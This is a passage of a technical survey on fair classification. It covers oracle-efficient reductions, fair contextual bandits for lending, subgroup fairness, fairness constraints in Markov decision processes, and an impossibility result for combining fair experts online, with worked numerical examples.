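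Suppose the algorithm's answer exceeds the tolerance by x because the first group's rate is too high. The lender could mix in, with probability x, the rule that accepts only the second group. This brings the difference back within the tolerance and raises the error by at most x. Violating the constraint by x therefore reduces the error by at most x, while a cap of B = 2 allows a penalty of 2x. With this mixture as Q, the earlier inequality, err(Q̂) + Bx ≤ err(Q) + 2ν, gives x ≤ 2ν.

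With ν = 0.01, the excess violation is at most 0.02, compared with 0.10 under the general bound with a cap of 10. At a tolerance of 0.05, Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper limits the computation to about 194,000 rounds, compared with up to 26 million for parity with a cap of 10. The lender can remove the remaining excess by tightening the tolerance by 2ν in advance, which adds at most 2ν to the error.

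This improvement requires the lender to use each applicant's group when deciding, which the original reduction did not. A lender who is not allowed to use the group could repair violations by mixing in the rule that accepts everyone, but this is a weaker remedy and requires a cap of about 2/γ. At a tolerance of 0.05, the cap would be 40 and the limit on the number of rounds would be 400 times as high.

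### Why two classifiers are enough

We can explain the third step by plotting each classifier as a point, with its cost on one axis and its difference in false positive rates on the other. The mixtures fill the polygon around these points. The constraint allows only the part of the polygon where the difference is between −γ and γ, and a lowest-cost point in that part can always be found at a corner or on an edge of the polygon. A corner is one classifier and an edge joins two, so the best mixture needs at most two classifiers. The best mixture of h₁ and h₂ in the earlier example had this form.

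Small mixtures also make it possible to certify fairness from limited data. A family of 1,000 classifiers has about 500,000 pairs, but the sampling error grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With high probability, every pair that passes the test on the exploration data is therefore nearly fair in the population, so the lender can use any of these pairs without testing it again.

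### Learning from acceptances alone

The last step uses an algorithm for contextual bandits. These are repeated decision problems in which the learner sees a person's features, chooses an action and then observes the loss from that action only. The lender knows even less, because after a rejection it cannot tell whether it made a mistake. Bechavod and colleagues close this gap by changing the losses:

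| Decision | True loss | Loss used by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a repayer | 0 | 0 |
| Accept a non-payer | 1 | 2 |
| Reject a repayer | 1 | 1 |
| Reject a non-payer | 0 | 1 |

The change adds 1 to the loss on every non-payer, whatever the lender decides, so the difference in total loss between any two classifiers stays the same. But a rejection now always has a loss of 1, which the lender knows without seeing the label. The algorithm needs losses between 0 and 1, so the lender halves the new losses, which doubles the regret bound.

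The lender must also evaluate pairs it is not currently using. It does this by weighting each decision by the inverse of its probability, so a loan it had a 10% chance of granting counts ten times. The resulting estimates are correct on average but can be very noisy when the probabilities are small.

In each round, the algorithm controls the noise by choosing a probability distribution over pairs that meets two conditions. The pairs it weights heavily must have low estimated regret, and the estimate for every fair pair must have limited variance, with stricter limits for pairs that have done well so far. To compute such a distribution, the algorithm calls the fair oracle to find the pair that most exceeds its variance limit, gives that pair more weight, and repeats. Bechavod and colleagues adapted this procedure from a 2014 bandit algorithm by Alekh Agarwal, John Langford and others. The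 original proof assumed an exact oracle, so they had to extend it to an approximate one.

In every round, the lender also reserves a small fixed probability for accepting whoever applies and the same probability for rejecting them. This keeps the estimates stable, and because it treats all applicants alike, it cannot widen the gap between groups. The rest of the distribution consists of pairs that passed the fairness test, and an average of fair mixtures is fair.

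An older bandit algorithm, EXP4, could achieve the same rates, but it would have to keep a separate weight for every fair pair and every mixing proportion, which quickly becomes impossible for large families such as decision trees. The new algorithm is oracle-efficient, but its proof again assumes an exact cost-sensitive learner.

### Regret and the fairness gap

Theorem 3.1 of the paper gives the guarantee for T rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the randomized classifier in every round satisfies the tolerance γ + β, where

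β is of order √ln(|H|/δ) / T^(1/4)

and the expected regret is of order √T × ln(|H|/δ), up to further logarithmic factors. Here |H| is the number of classifiers in the family, and δ must be at most 1/√T.

The fourth root comes from the length of the first phase. The lender explores for about √T rounds, and sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, which gives T^(−1/4). A longer first phase gives a smaller gap. More generally, the lender can explore for about T^(2α) rounds, with α anywhere from 1/4 to 1/2, and obtain a gap of order T^(−α) with regret of order T^(2α). For a million rounds, without constants and logarithms, this gives:

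| α | Regret | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

In the last row, the lender accepts everyone for the whole period and never uses what it learns. In the first row, the regret has the same order as for a bandit algorithm with no fairness constraint. Earlier work on fair bandits required fairness between individuals and needed strong assumptions about the data to get useful bounds. Bechavod and colleagues use a group constraint instead and make no such assumptions.

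A much simpler method is also on this frontier. The lender can accept everyone for N rounds, run the 2018 method once on the resulting data, and use that rule from then on. Its regret is about N from accepting everyone plus T/√N from using an imperfect rule afterwards. With N = T^(2/3), both terms are of order T^(2/3) and the gap is of order T^(−1/3), which matches the middle row. Bechavod and colleagues call this regret suboptimal, but the method has a smaller gap than Theorem 3.1 gives.

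The bandit phase therefore improves the regret rate only if the lender explores for fewer than T^(2/3) rounds. With 1,000 exploration rounds out of a million, the simple method's regret is about 33,000 and the bandit algorithm's is about 1,000. With 10,000 or more, their regrets are of the same order, and the simple method is far easier to run.

If H has 1,000 classifiers and δ is 0.001, then ln(|H|/δ) is 13.8. Including this factor raises the gap in the first row from 0.03 to 0.12 and the regret from 1,000 to about 14,000. For a lender who wants to choose β directly, the paper also gives regret of order ln(|H|/δ)/β² + √T × ln(|H|/δ). The table below shows this regret for a million rounds, with all other factors set to 1.

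| Fairness gap β | From exploration | From the bandit phase | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1,000 | 13,800 | 14,800 |
| 0.03 | 15,400 | 13,800 | 29,200 |
| 0.01 | 138,000 | 13,800 | 152,000 |

A gap of 0.01 now requires the lender to accept everyone for about a seventh of the rounds. Even these figures are optimistic, because the constants in the proof are large. At the millionth round, the proof bounds a classifier's estimation error by about 48, although the regret in one round cannot exceed 1. The bound becomes informative only after several billion rounds. The theorem describes how regret and unfairness shrink as T grows, but a lender should not use it to predict their values.

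### Two populations that are hard to tell apart

No algorithm can improve on this frontier. Bechavod and colleagues proved it by constructing two populations that look almost the same but require different rules. Each has eight equally common types of applicant, four in each group. Type 3 always repays and type 4 never does. The other two types have repayment rates close to 50%, and these are the rates when the tolerance γ is 0.01:

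| | First group, type 1 / type 2 | Second group, type 1 / type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Population D₁ | 54% / 46% | 46% / 54% |
| Population D₂ | 54% / 46% | 54% / 46% |

The lender has four classifiers. One accepts everyone, and another rejects everyone. Classifier f₁ accepts types 1 and 3 in both groups. Classifier f₂ accepts types 1 and 3 in the first group and types 2 and 3 in the second.

| Classifier | Error in D₁ | Gap in D₁ | Error in D₂ | Gap in D₂ |
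|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 25% | 0.04 | 23% | 0 |
| f₂ | 23% | 0 | 25% | 0.04 |
| Accept or reject everyone | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

In either population, one of the two selective classifiers is exactly fair and the other has four times the permitted gap. The unfair one is f₁ in D₁ and f₂ in D₂. Until the lender knows which population it faces, it can therefore use each classifier with a probability of at most 1/4. It must treat everyone alike at least half of the time, with an error of 50% instead of 23%.

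This lasts until the lender has enough labels to distinguish a repayment rate of 54% from one of 46% in the second group. To do so with a 5% chance of error, it needs to accept roughly 1,700 people. If the tolerance is 0.005, the rates are 52% and 48%, and the lender needs to accept about four times as many. The time required grows as 1/γ². Setting γ to T^(−α) therefore gives regret of at least order T^(2α) compared with the best exactly fair rule, regardless of the lender's algorithm or computing power. This result also describes only growth rates, because the constant in the formal proof is so small that at γ = 0.01 the proof covers less than one round.

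The proof would still hold if the lender could see the labels of rejected applicants, because it assumes that every applicant provides information. The unavoidable loss comes from having to be fair in the early rounds with no data. A lender who started with a representative labelled sample, as the batch setting assumes, could avoid this loss.

### Who can afford to accept everyone?

The procedure uses the 2018 method unchanged as a subroutine. That method still needs complete labels, which the first phase provides. Whether a real lender could follow the procedure depends mainly on that phase.

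The lender measures fairness only on the exploration records and never updates them. If a recession changes who applies or who repays, the certificate of fairness no longer applies to the population. The guarantee also does not cover an adversary who chooses the order of applicants. The model assumes that each label arrives before the next decision, but a loan may take years to repay. The delay is shorter for micro-loans and short-term hiring, which Bechavod and colleagues mention as applications.

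The theorem also requires non-payers to make up a constant share of applicants in each of the two groups. Small groups are as much a problem here as in the batch setting. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, 1,000 exploration rounds will include about 20 of its members, far too few to certify a fairness gap of 0.03.

The direct cost of lending to gain information is the money lost on defaults. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, object that a bank would be unlikely to accept huge losses in certain years in exchange for information. In their experiments, a default costs 500 and a repaid loan earns 200. At these values, the hypothetical bank with 8,000 applicants, of whom only 27.5% repay, would lose about 308 per applicant by accepting everyone. The regret in Theorem 3.1 does not fully reflect this loss, because it counts a default and the rejection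 of someone who would have repaid as equally bad.

Some lenders have nevertheless run small versions of this experiment. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that the German lender Kreditech granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. These loans defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of ordinary accepted loans, which is expensive but not ruinous. Such samples are rare, and Kozodoi and colleagues, who had one from a micro-lender, knew of only a few earlier studies with similar data.

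A lender could also spread the losses over time by accepting each applicant with the same probability, say 10%. This is exactly fair as well. Collecting the labels would take ten times as long, with about the same number of defaults, and the lender would turn away 90% of its good customers in the meantime.

Exploration can also harm borrowers. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that its burden can fall unfairly on one part of the population, and calls for more work on the ethics of exploration. Accepting everyone equalises the false positive rates, but at the hypothetical bank 90% of the young borrowers would default, compared with 67% of the experienced ones. If a default damages a person's credit record, the first phase would harm a larger share of the young borrowers.

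Keswani and colleagues propose making a few exploratory loans in every round while capping the share of all loans that default. The lender uses a trained classifier for types of applicants it knows well, and grants a limited number of exploratory loans to others. Suppose the cap is 15% and at most 7.5% of the ordinary loans default. For every 100 ordinary loans, the lender can then make 8 exploratory ones, because even if all 8 default, the overall rate stays below 15%. The lender must start with a rule that already meets the cap, and each round must have enough applicants to cover all the types.

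They tested the method on Californian census records, using income above $50,000 as a proxy for repayment. With fairness constraints on both the classifier and the exploration, it earned 74,100 per round, against 75,700 for an ideal classifier trained on complete labels. The gap in true positive rates between Black and white people was 6 percentage points, compared with 11 for a fair classifier that did not explore, though the gaps varied widely between runs. They did not compare the method with the algorithm of Bechavod and colleagues.

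Keswani and colleagues' method protects the lender by limiting its losses in every round, but its fairness constraint on the classifier covers only the kinds of applicants for whom the lender already has enough labels. Bechavod and colleagues' method protects applicants by guaranteeing nearly equal false positive rates across the whole population from the first applicant onwards. The lender takes the resulting losses at the start, when it knows least about its borrowers.

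## Many overlapping groups, and decisions that change later states

Bechavod and colleagues' guarantee covers two groups. A lender with more groups to protect can write a longer list of constraints, but it may satisfy all of them and still treat some combination of the groups badly. Suppose the four combinations of gender and experience are equally large, and the lender accepts these shares of them:

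| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Young | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The classifier satisfies demographic parity for gender and for experience, yet it accepts young men and experienced women only a third as often as everyone else. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, called this "fairness gerrymandering" and pointed out that it can happen by accident. In their more extreme example, a classifier accepts all black men and white women and nobody else.

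The lender could add the four combinations to its list, since the 2018 method allows groups to overlap. But 18 yes-or-no attributes have 262,144 combinations. Listing them all would greatly increase the work in each round, because the constraint player has to compute every group's rate and update every score. The number of rounds would increase much less, since it grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. If the attributes are numerical and any linear rule can define a group, a sample of 2,000 people may contain more than 10⁴⁰ different groups.

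The method of Alabi and colleagues also allows overlapping groups, and it can optimise any continuous function of the group losses. However, it searches a grid over all combinations of those losses. With a spacing of 0.1, the grid has about 15,000 points for four groups and about 26 billion for ten.

### Which groups to protect

No lender can protect every set of people, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set it misjudges. Kearns and colleagues therefore protect only the groups that rules from a chosen family can define using the protected attributes. The family must have a bounded VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of people that its rules can split in every possible way.

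They also weight each group by its size. For parity, the constraint on group g is

(share of applicants in g) × |acceptance rate of g − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ

In the table, each combination has a weighted gap of 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. For false positive rates, the first factor is the share of all applicants who belong to g and do not repay.

The weighting lets one bound on sampling error cover all the groups, however small. The sampling error of a group's rate is roughly 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of members in the sample. Multiplying by the group's share, n_g/n, gives √n_g/n, which is never more than 1/√n. But the weighting also leaves small groups with little protection. With γ = 0.01, the rate for a group with a quarter of the applicants may differ from the overall rate by 4 percentage points, the rate for a group with 2% of them may differ by 50, and a group with 1% can never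 violate the constraint.

### The constraint player becomes a learner

The constraint player's best response is to put its whole budget on the group with the largest weighted gap, and it can find this group without listing all the others. For parity, each applicant gets a score equal to their probability of acceptance minus the overall acceptance rate. In the table, experienced men and young women score +0.20 and the others −0.20. A group's weighted gap is the absolute value of the sum of its members' scores, divided by n. The constraint player therefore needs the rule whose members have the highest or lowest total score. This is a cost-sensitive problem like the learner's, with "include in the group" in place of "accept".

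This search is also a prediction problem. Suppose the lender accepts half of all applicants, and someone who sees only the protected attributes guesses that it accepts the members of g and rejects everyone else. If g has an above-average acceptance rate, the guesses are correct with probability ½ plus twice the weighted gap. For example, if g contains a quarter of the applicants and the lender accepts 90% of them, the weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 and the guesses are right 70% of the time. For a group with a below-average rate, the opposite guesses do equally well. The group with the largest weighted gap in either direction is therefore the best predictor of the lender's decisions.

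Agnostic learning means finding the best predictor in a family without assuming that any of them is perfect. Kearns and colleagues proved that checking a classifier for subgroup fairness is equivalent, up to constant factors, to a weak form of agnostic learning. In the weak form, the learner only has to beat random guessing by some margin when a good predictor exists. Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple families, such as linear rules or combinations of yes-or-no attributes. So even checking whether a given classifier is fair to all the subgroups can be intractable. Woodworth and colleagues had earlier shown only that finding a fair classifier is hard.

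The equivalence holds for each distribution of data separately, so a heuristic that learns well on a particular data set can also find unfairness there. An outside inspector could run the heuristic without seeing the lender's other features, because it needs only the protected attributes, the decisions and, for error rates, the labels.

### Two ways to play the game

If each player has an oracle, neither needs a list of groups any longer. Kearns and colleagues reverse the roles in the 2018 method, so the constraint player best-responds and the learner must adjust gradually.

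The learner uses Follow the Perturbed Leader. In each round it sums each applicant's costs from all earlier rounds, adds random noise, and calls the cost-sensitive learner on the result. This algorithm has low regret against any sequence of penalties, so the final mixture satisfies the same bounds on error and violation as the 2018 method with a cap of 1/ν.

The required number of rounds is 4√n × ln(2/δ)/ν⁴, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For 1,994 records, ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 6.6 million rounds. The constraint player must respond to the learner's whole distribution, so the learner must draw many classifiers in every round. With 18 protected attributes and the proof's unspecified constant set to 1, it needs about 90 million draws per round, each requiring an oracle call. The result may still exceed γ by 0.12. The guarantee is polynomial-time but unusable in practice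 at this size.

In their experiments, they used fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the average of the other's past choices. It needs one oracle call per player per round and no random noise. Fictitious play converges to a saddle point in the limit, but there is no useful general bound on how long this takes.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested fictitious play on four data sets of 396 to 2,053 records, constraining false positive rates. Both players used linear rules fitted by regression. In the Communities and Crime data, each record is a US community, the task is to predict high violent crime, and the 18 protected attributes mostly describe racial composition. On these data, the unconstrained classifier had an error of 12% and a weighted gap of 0.026, equivalent to a 26-point difference in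 false positive rates for a group with a tenth of the weight. Fictitious play reduced the gap to below 0.005 and raised the error to 16%.

They also ran a version of the 2018 method with constraints on single attributes only. It did much worse on subgroup fairness on three of the four data sets, so gerrymandering does arise in ordinary training. On the fourth, the law school data, single-attribute constraints gave almost the same subgroup fairness.

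A constraint player with an imperfect oracle may miss the worst-treated group, which would make a classifier look fairer than it is. To check for this, Kearns and colleagues restricted the crime data to two protected attributes and measured all 400 groups on a grid. The largest weighted gap fell from 0.028 in the first round to below 0.0028 by round 1,301, so the heuristic oracle had not overlooked a large violation. This search is impossible with 18 attributes. On the Adult income data, error and unfairness were still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds.

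All these figures come from the training data. For the crime data, the general bound on the difference between sample and population is about 0.7 even without its constants, far too large to certify a gap of 0.005. Generalisation is usually much better than such bounds guarantee, but these experiments did not measure it.

### Markov decision processes

So far a decision has affected only the applicant's outcome and what the lender learns. A loan can also change the borrower's credit score, and so the next decision about the same person. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, which consists of:

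- a set of states, such as a person's group and credit score;
- a set of actions, such as accepting or rejecting;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state and depends only on the current state and action;
- a reward for each action in each state;
- a distribution of starting states and a number of steps H, which together define an episode.

A policy specifies how to choose an action in each state at each step. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

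*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) extends the subgroup game to this model. One of its examples is distributing disaster relief across neighbourhoods. Each state belongs to one or more groups, and a reward earned in a state counts for all of its groups. The learner maximises total reward, subject to every group receiving at least a floor f per episode. Unlike a parity constraint, the floor allows groups to receive unequal amounts.

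For given multipliers λ, the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward

r(s, a) + Σ λ_g × (r(s, a) × g(s) − f/H)

where g(s) is 1 if state s belongs to group g and 0 otherwise. If the constraint player sets a multiplier of 2 on one group, rewards in that group's states count three times. The players' choices and oracles compare as follows:

| | 2018 method | Many subgroups | Markov decision process |
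|---|---|---|---|
| Learner picks | A classifier | A classifier | A policy |
| Learner's oracle | Cost-sensitive learner | Cost-sensitive learner | Reinforcement learning with one reward |
| Constraint player picks | A multiplier for every constraint | One group to penalise | One group to penalise |
| Constraint player's oracle | None needed | Cost-sensitive learner for groups | Optimiser over groups |

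Eaton and colleagues give three results, which depend on the sizes and structure of the problem. When there are few enough states to list, the game reaches an approximate saddle point in polynomial time, and the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But the bound also contains the sixth power of the number of states, so with 20 states, a cap of 10 and an accuracy of 0.1, the game needs about 20 trillion rounds.

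When there are too many states to list, the paper gives a polynomial bound if the groups have a small "separator set", a short list of test states on which any two different groups disagree at least once. If each group consists of everyone who has certain yes-or-no attributes, d test states are enough for d attributes. Each test state lacks exactly one attribute, so it shows whether a group requires that attribute. For other kinds of groups, the paper uses fictitious play and can guarantee convergence only in the limit.

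The experiment used fictitious play on a small network. An agent moves between linked nodes, which fall into three groups that earn it 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 per step. Better-connected nodes earn more. Without constraints, the agent heads for a node worth 0.3 and stays there. With a floor of 0.04 per step for each group, every group reached the floor within a few rounds. Ignoring travel time, the floor requires the agent to spend at least 40% of its steps in the poorest group and 20% in the middle one, which lowers its best possible average from 0.30 to 0.20. The test shows that the game works on a small problem with an exact oracle. The three groups did not overlap, so only the proofs support the claims about very many intersecting groups.

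The guarantee holds on average over a random mixture of policies, so a group may still fare badly under some of them. Eaton and colleagues propose counting only shortfalls below the floor, so that a surplus under one policy cannot offset a shortfall under another. But their formal version averages over the mixture before measuring the shortfall, so it permits the same mixtures as before. A mixture of two policies that each neglect a different group could therefore still pass. Excluding it would require applying the constraint to each policy separately.

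### Why the transition rule must stay fixed

The game can handle decisions with lasting effects because a round is now a whole episode, and every episode starts from the same distribution of states and follows the same transition rule. A policy's expected rewards are therefore the same in every round, whatever the learner did before. The proof depends on this because it treats the average result over the rounds as the result of drawing one of the policies at random.

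The learner must draw one policy at the start of each episode and follow it until the episode ends. Suppose an episode has two turns, and the reward is 1 if both go the same way and 0 otherwise. Choosing between "always left" and "always right" with one fair coin toss at the start earns 1, while tossing the coin before each turn earns ½ on average.

Constraints on rates cause a further difficulty, because the rate for a mixture of policies is no longer the average of the policies' rates. Predictive parity has the same problem in the batch setting. Here, for example, the share of repayers whom a lender accepts over several years is a ratio whose denominator, the number of repayers, depends on earlier loans. Eaton and colleagues avoid the problem by constraining total rewards.

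The argument would fail if an adversary could change the transition rule after watching earlier episodes. A policy that did well in round 3 might do badly if used again, so the average over past rounds would not predict the mixture's future performance. Even without an adversary, a lender cannot return its customers to their original credit scores for another round, so it would have to play the game in a simulator or find many separate populations that follow the same transition rule.

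### Costs now and gains later

A constraint that looks fair at the time of the decision can harm people later. If a repaid loan raises a credit score by 1 point and a default lowers it by 2, a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. Under the earlier parity rule, the bank lent to about 467 people who would not repay, and each of their scores would fall by 2 points.

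Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, therefore limit the difference between the groups' mean scores after the decisions. They define the price of fairness as the share of its maximum profit that the lender loses by meeting this constraint. Over a single step, the price can approach 100% as the permitted difference approaches zero, even if the two groups start with almost identical distributions.

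Over many steps, they show that a simple investment policy can do much better. It lends to everyone whose score should rise if they get a loan, including people on whom the lender expects to lose money at first. As scores rise towards the maximum, the difference between the groups shrinks and the early losses become negligible compared with total profit. Under suitable assumptions, the price of fairness falls to nearly zero, or to zero if the lender observes several outcomes for each person before updating the score.

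The results depend heavily on the assumptions. The version with one outcome per update assumes that people whose scores should rise almost never default. With a failure rate of at most 1%, lending to such a person is unprofitable only if a default costs more than 99 times what a repaid loan earns. The other version assumes that a loan raises the expected score of every applicant. In a simulation with a million people and 100 steps, the investment policy earned more than a policy that maximised immediate profit, and it narrowed the gap, although the success rates violated one of the assumptions. Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that equal means do not rule out gerrymandering.

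Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study a narrower problem, in which a lender compares policies on past data, each with a different weight on fairness, and chooses one. After the first decisions have changed people's scores, a fairer policy can turn out better for both the lender and the applicants if its better effect on the population outweighs its worse result on the original data.

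This is most likely near the lender's break-even point. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4, so the lender breaks even on an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. If repaying the first loan raises that chance to 85%, a second loan has an expected profit of 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25. If the applicant defaults, the lender refuses the second loan and loses nothing more. Approving the first loan therefore brings an expected total profit of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, while rejecting the applicant brings none.

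Slightly relaxing the threshold for the disadvantaged group can therefore increase later profit. If the fairness objective is to help the worst-off group, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that every sufficiently small fairness weight, including zero, is then worse than some larger one. If the objective is to equalise the groups, the lender may also reject more people from the advantaged group. The result then requires that the gain from the disadvantaged group exceed the loss from the advantaged group, and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the advantaged one. On US credit scores, with losses counted only for accepted applicants, every weight below some minimum was worse than some larger one. This minimum was higher when repayment raised scores more relative to how much default lowered them.

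The conclusion is less reassuring when the lender minimises classification error, the usual objective in the 2018 method. For a person with a 50% chance of repaying, either decision is wrong half the time. If a default lowers that chance to 20%, rejection is wrong only 20% of the time, so the lender's error falls because the borrower is worse off. A later improvement in accuracy therefore does not show that lending helped anyone.

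### Long-term fairness without the rejected applicants' labels

These two analyses assume that the lender knows how repayment depends on the score. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* drops this assumption and combines changing scores with missing labels. Equal opportunity cannot be measured from accepted people alone, because every repayer among them was accepted and the measured gap is therefore always zero.

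The proposed remedy is to predict the missing labels, but prediction errors can hide a real gap. Suppose the lender rejects 60% of young applicants and 20% of experienced ones, and the predictor overstates the repayment rate of rejected applicants by 10 percentage points in both groups. This raises the estimated repayment rate by 6 points for young applicants and 2 points for experienced ones, so the estimates show no gap if the true rate is 4 points lower for young applicants.

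The true gap stays below a tolerance ω if the measured gap and the possible effect of prediction errors are each below ω/2. For equal opportunity, the limits are stricter. The lender can estimate the errors by reweighting data on people it accepted in the past, provided it has sometimes accepted every type of person it now rejects. The resulting algorithm, SELLF, uses reinforcement learning with one penalty for the measured gap and another for rejecting types of people rarely accepted before.

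In a simulated loan market with a tolerance of 0.05, SELLF kept the gap in true positive rates small but gave up about 60% of the profit:

| Method | Average gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 0.38 | 625 |
| Earlier fairness method, using accepted applicants' labels | 0.37 | 627 |
| Same earlier method, given all labels | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 |

In a school admissions simulation, where the aim was to equalise the groups' chances of passing an exam, no method met the tolerance. SELLF and the earlier method with all labels both reached a gap of 0.12, compared with 0.15 for the method that ignored fairness.

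SELLF relies on occasionally accepting doubtful applicants, with the same costs to lenders and borrowers as before. A variant that always rejected anyone with an acceptance probability below 25% still kept the gap at 0.05 in the loan market, so the method tolerated somewhat less exploration. The analysis also assumes that scores keep responding to decisions in the same way. If this changes, the suggested remedy is to retrain periodically, but records from before the change may give the wrong estimate of the predictor's errors.

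## People who arrive in an adversary's order: an impossibility result

Every fairness guarantee so far depends on something that stays fixed, either the distribution of applicants or the rule by which their scores respond to decisions. Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018), in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, asked what happens to equalized odds when nothing is assumed to stay fixed. They made the lender's task as easy as possible in other respects. The lender has a short list of predictors that are already fair, learns the true label after every decision, including rejections, and only has to do about as well as the best predictor on the list. They proved that, in general, the lender still cannot do this while keeping the groups' false negative rates close.

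### Fair predictors, combined over time

In each round, an applicant arrives from one of two groups, drawn at random in fixed proportions. The lender sets the probability of following each predictor, and an adversary then chooses the label, which is whether the applicant repays. *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online* (Sun, Ramirez and colleagues, 2019) describes the adversary as choosing which individual arrives, but in these theorems the adversary chooses only the label.

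Blum and colleagues call a predictor fair in isolation if its false negative rate (the share of repayers it rejects) is the same in both groups on every possible sequence. A lender that combines such predictors is α-fair in composition if the expected false negative rates of its actual decisions differ by at most α, whatever the adversary does. The definition excludes sequences in which either group's repayers make up a vanishing share of the rounds. Unequal false negative rates alone are enough to violate equalized odds.

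On a fixed sample, this task is trivial. The lender picks the most accurate predictor, and the lender's decisions are fair because that predictor is fair. The task is almost as easy when people are drawn independently from one distribution, since the lender can find the best of d predictors in about log d rounds and follow it from then on. Any difficulty must therefore come from the order of the labels. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed more generally that classifiers that are fair in isolation do not necessarily form a fair system.

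### Theorem 1: two equal groups and two phases

The first theorem covers lenders that ignore group membership, and it uses two predictors. Predictor hₙ rejects everyone, so its false negative rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in both groups. Predictor hᵤ makes a mistake on any applicant with probability just above 1/4, so both of its error rates are just above 25% in both groups.

With 8,000 applicants, the sequence looks like this:

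| | First 4,000 applicants | Last 4,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2,000, of whom 1,000 repay | 2,000, of whom 1,000 repay |
| Group B | 2,000, of whom none repay | 2,000, all of whom repay |
| Mistakes by hₙ | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Mistakes by hᵤ | just over 1,000 | just over 1,000 |

The groups are the same size, and half of each group repays. Low regret nevertheless dictates almost everything the lender does:

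1. In the first half, hₙ is slightly more accurate, so the lender has to follow it nearly all the time. If it did not, the adversary would make every later applicant a non-payer. Then hₙ would make no more mistakes, and the lender could never catch up with it. By following hₙ, the lender rejects all 1,000 of group A's repayers. Group B has no repayers to reject.
2. In the second half, hₙ is wrong about 75% of applicants and hᵤ about 25%. Over the whole sequence hᵤ makes just over 2,000 mistakes, and the lender has already made about 1,000. It therefore has to switch to hᵤ quickly. It then rejects about 250 of group A's 1,000 repayers and 500 of group B's 2,000.

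| | Repayers | Rejected in first half | Rejected in second half | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 62.5%, or 5/8 |
| Group B | 2,000 | 0 | 500 | 25%, or 1/4 |

The gap is 3/8. The lender makes about 2,000 mistakes in total, the same as if it had used hᵤ throughout, so its regret is low. But hᵤ would have made about 1,000 mistakes in each group, while the lender makes 1,500 in group A and 500 in group B.

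The proof sets hᵤ's error to 1/4 + √ε for a small ε. In the first half, each use of hᵤ adds √ε to the lender's expected loss. If the lender used hᵤ in more than √ε × T of the T rounds, this added loss would exceed εT, violating the low-regret requirement. In the second half, a similar calculation shows that the lender can use hₙ in at most 16√ε × T rounds. In the limit of many rounds, group A's false negative rate is therefore at least 5/8 − √ε and group B's is at most 1/4 + 33√ε, so the gap is at least 3/8 − 34√ε. (The last line of the published proof has a plus sign, but the bounds before it give a minus.) Choosing a small enough ε brings this lower bound arbitrarily close to 3/8.

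This adversary is oblivious, meaning that it fixes the whole plan for the labels before the first applicant arrives. It can do this because it knows the lender's algorithm and can work out in advance how often the lender will use hᵤ. The theorem also requires slightly less than low regret. The lender's loss may be up to 1 + ε times the best predictor's, plus an amount that grows more slowly than T.

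### Why an average of fair rules can be unfair

In Theorem 1, the lender follows a fair rule in every single round. We can see where the unfairness comes from by writing each group's false negative rate as a weighted average over rounds:

FNR(g) = Σₜ w_g(t) × f(t)

Here f(t) is the false negative rate of the rule in round t, which is the same for both groups, and w_g(t) is the share of group g's repayers who arrive in that round. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

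FNR(A) − FNR(B) = Σₜ (w_A(t) − w_B(t)) × f(t)

The difference is zero if the rule never changes or if the two groups' repayers arrive at the same times. In Theorem 1 neither is true. Half of group A's repayers and none of group B's arrive while f is 1, and the rest arrive while f is about 1/4. The gap is therefore about (1/2 − 0) × 1 + (1/2 − 1) × 1/4 = 3/8.

The method of Agarwal and colleagues also averages classifiers over rounds, but it evaluates every classifier on the same records. The weights are therefore the same for every classifier, and the average of fair classifiers is fair. For example, if the lender used hₙ and hᵤ with probability 1/2 each for all 8,000 applicants, it would reject 5/8 of the repayers in each group. In the online setting, however, each applicant faces only the rule in force when they arrive. The 2018 proof assumes that everyone comes from one distribution, and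 that assumption fails here. The lender still has all the labels, and the constraint is still fixed and known.

Bechavod and colleagues could require fairness in every round without this problem, because their applicants also come from one fixed population. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, note more generally that a classifier designed to be fair on a fixed distribution stays fair in the long run only if the distribution doesn't change.

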